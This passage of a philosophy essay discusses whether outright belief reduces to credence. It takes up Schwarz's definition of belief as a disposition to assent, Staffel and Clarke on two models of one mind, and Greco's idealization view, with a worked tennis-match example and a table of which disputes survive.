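Saul Kripke proposed that if a normal English speaker sincerely assents to a sentence on reflection, he believes the proposition it expresses. Schwarz strengthens this sufficient condition into a definition, on which to believe that *p* is to be disposed to assent sincerely to a translation of "*p*" into a language in which one is competent. He credits the general idea to W. V. Quine and Rudolf Carnap, and to Patrick Maher, who defended it in *Betting on Theories*.

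Schwarz treats other terms similarly. Someone who says "It's raining" might be insincere, might be sincere but have no evidence, or might have strong but misleading evidence, so that what she says is false. Each case falls short of the norms for assertion in a different way, and Schwarz uses "belief", "justification" and "truth" as names for what is missing in each. He uses "knowledge" for everything the norms require. On this interpretation, he says, traditional epistemology is part of pragmatics, the study of how people use language.

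The definition gives him an ungraded notion of belief, and he agrees that it makes sense to ask how this notion relates to credence, though he expects the answer to be complicated. What someone may assert depends on the conversation, on the stakes and perhaps on whether she would have an excuse if she were wrong. Assent can also differ between sentences with the same credence. The standard theory of credence assigns 1 to both 1 + 1 = 2 and 567 × 123 = 69,741, but someone who hasn't done the multiplication will assent only to the first. No rule could determine from standard credences alone which of them she believes in this sense.

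Schwarz admits that his definition doesn't fit every use of "belief". On this definition, a dog can't believe that a bone is under the tree. The word "sincerely" also needs explaining. If assenting sincerely means saying what one believes, the definition is circular. Schwarz could say instead that a sincere speaker isn't trying to mislead anyone, but someone practising a foreign language can say things she doesn't believe without trying to mislead.

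These problems of detail matter less than the concession. A disposition to assent is a fact about a person as well as about a word. MacFarlane, who thinks belief exists so that people can give one another reasons, also ties it to what they can say and defend. He and Schwarz could agree that someone is ready to say "It will rain" and still disagree about why. Schwarz would explain this by her credences and the rules of her language, whereas a dualist would say she is ready because she believes it will rain.

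### Two models of one mind

In his reply "Two in the model, one in the head", Clarke takes up Staffel's distinction between mental states and models of them. He grants that theorists need both an all-or-nothing concept and a graded one, but he thinks both describe a single kind of state, which behaves differently at its maximum. Staffel agrees that if we represent confidence by numbers from 0 to 1, the best way to represent outright belief is as credence 1 in a context. They disagree about whether outright belief and credence are the same kind of mental state.

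Someone might go further and say there is nothing else to disagree about. In one of Staffel's examples, you wonder whether it will rain at a tennis match but have forgotten where the match is.

| City | Credence that the match is there | Credence in rain if it is |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 0.48 | 0.7 |
| Boston | 0.48 | 0.9 |
| Los Angeles | 0.04 | 0.1 |

If you consider all three cities, your credence in rain should be 0.336 + 0.432 + 0.004 = 0.772. If you take it for granted that the match is in New York or Boston, it should be 0.8. One theorist might say you believe outright that the match is in one of those two cities, and another might say you are 0.96 confident that it is. Both descriptions are simplifications. Perhaps each is useful for some purposes, and there is no further question about which is correct.

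But the two descriptions predict different answers when someone asks you how likely rain is, and psychologists can test which answer people give. Staffel also raises a difficulty for the tidier model. If you ignore the possibility that the match is in Los Angeles, you stay coherent only by adjusting all your other credences as if you had learned that it isn't there. That adjustment could take more effort than ignoring the possibility saves. Staffel suggests that people may have to live with some incoherence, and Clarke that they may only approximate the adjustment. Whether they do is an empirical question rather than a choice between models.

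Greco (2023), in *Idealization in epistemology*, argues that building idealised models is probably the best epistemologists can do. Thorstad, in a review also titled *Idealization in epistemology*, explains Greco's contrast between an ambitious modeller, who wants one fully accurate theory, and a modest one, who is content with a patchwork of partial models. For example, David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street ran east to west, that the nearby railway ran north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Greco would explain some of Lewis's actions by attributing one consistent set of beliefs to him, and the rest by attributing a different consistent set.

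Greco doesn't use both belief and credence, although one would expect a modest modeller to. He argues that whatever full belief can do in a model, credences can do at least as well. According to Roussos (2024), in *Daniel Greco's Idealization in Epistemology*, Greco thinks that neither belief nor credence fits all the legal cases about high probability. He prefers credence because it belongs to decision theory and is therefore simpler and more general. Roussos calls the result "something like a credence-only view" and says it is in tension with the permissive attitude Greco takes elsewhere.

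Greco also considers the objection that credences are too complex for limited creatures to use. He replies that such creatures can use Bayesian models that include only a few possibilities. Thorstad says that Greco offers little argument for this, and that many of the best descriptive theories of human reasoning still use coarse-grained attitudes. The reply may also reintroduce belief under another name. If your model of the tennis match leaves out Los Angeles, a dualist will say that leaving it out amounts to taking for granted that the match is somewhere else.

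Thorstad notes that Greco is often an anti-realist about what these models describe. On Greco's view, describing people in mental terms is justified partly because humans find such descriptions manageable. If the only facts about the mind are facts about which models are useful, then neither belief nor credence is more basic than the other, and the question of reduction is confused after all. Schwarz's argument doesn't require anti-realism, since an earthquake has a strength whether or not anyone finds it useful to measure it.

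### What survives if the charge is right

If Schwarz is right that people have credences but no separate state of outright belief, some disputes would disappear, but most would continue in some form.

| Dispute | What becomes of it |
|---|---|
| Do belief and high credence always occur together, though they are distinct? | It disappears |
| Is belief credence 1, or credence above a threshold? | It becomes a question about when "she believes it" is true |
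| Should a rational person's beliefs satisfy closure? | It becomes a question about what she may assert |
| Do people ignore possibilities that they consider unlikely? | It remains a question for psychology |
| Are numerical credences more basic than comparisons of confidence? | It is unaffected |

The preface paradox is as hard to resolve for assertion as for belief, because an author can properly assert each claim in her book, but it would be odd for her to assert that they are all true.

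The psychological question is important whatever terms we use. If people have stable dispositions to take things for granted that can persist after their credence falls, then there is an all-or-nothing state that present credences don't determine. Schwarz could decline to call this state belief, but it would still be what many dualists have been describing.

Credence itself also raises a question of reduction. Schwarz is sympathetic to comparativism and recommends Miriam Khodadadeh Bowen's recent defence of it. But he thinks that philosophers need to say more about what it is to be more confident of one thing than of another, and that the explanation will ultimately have to mention dispositions to act.
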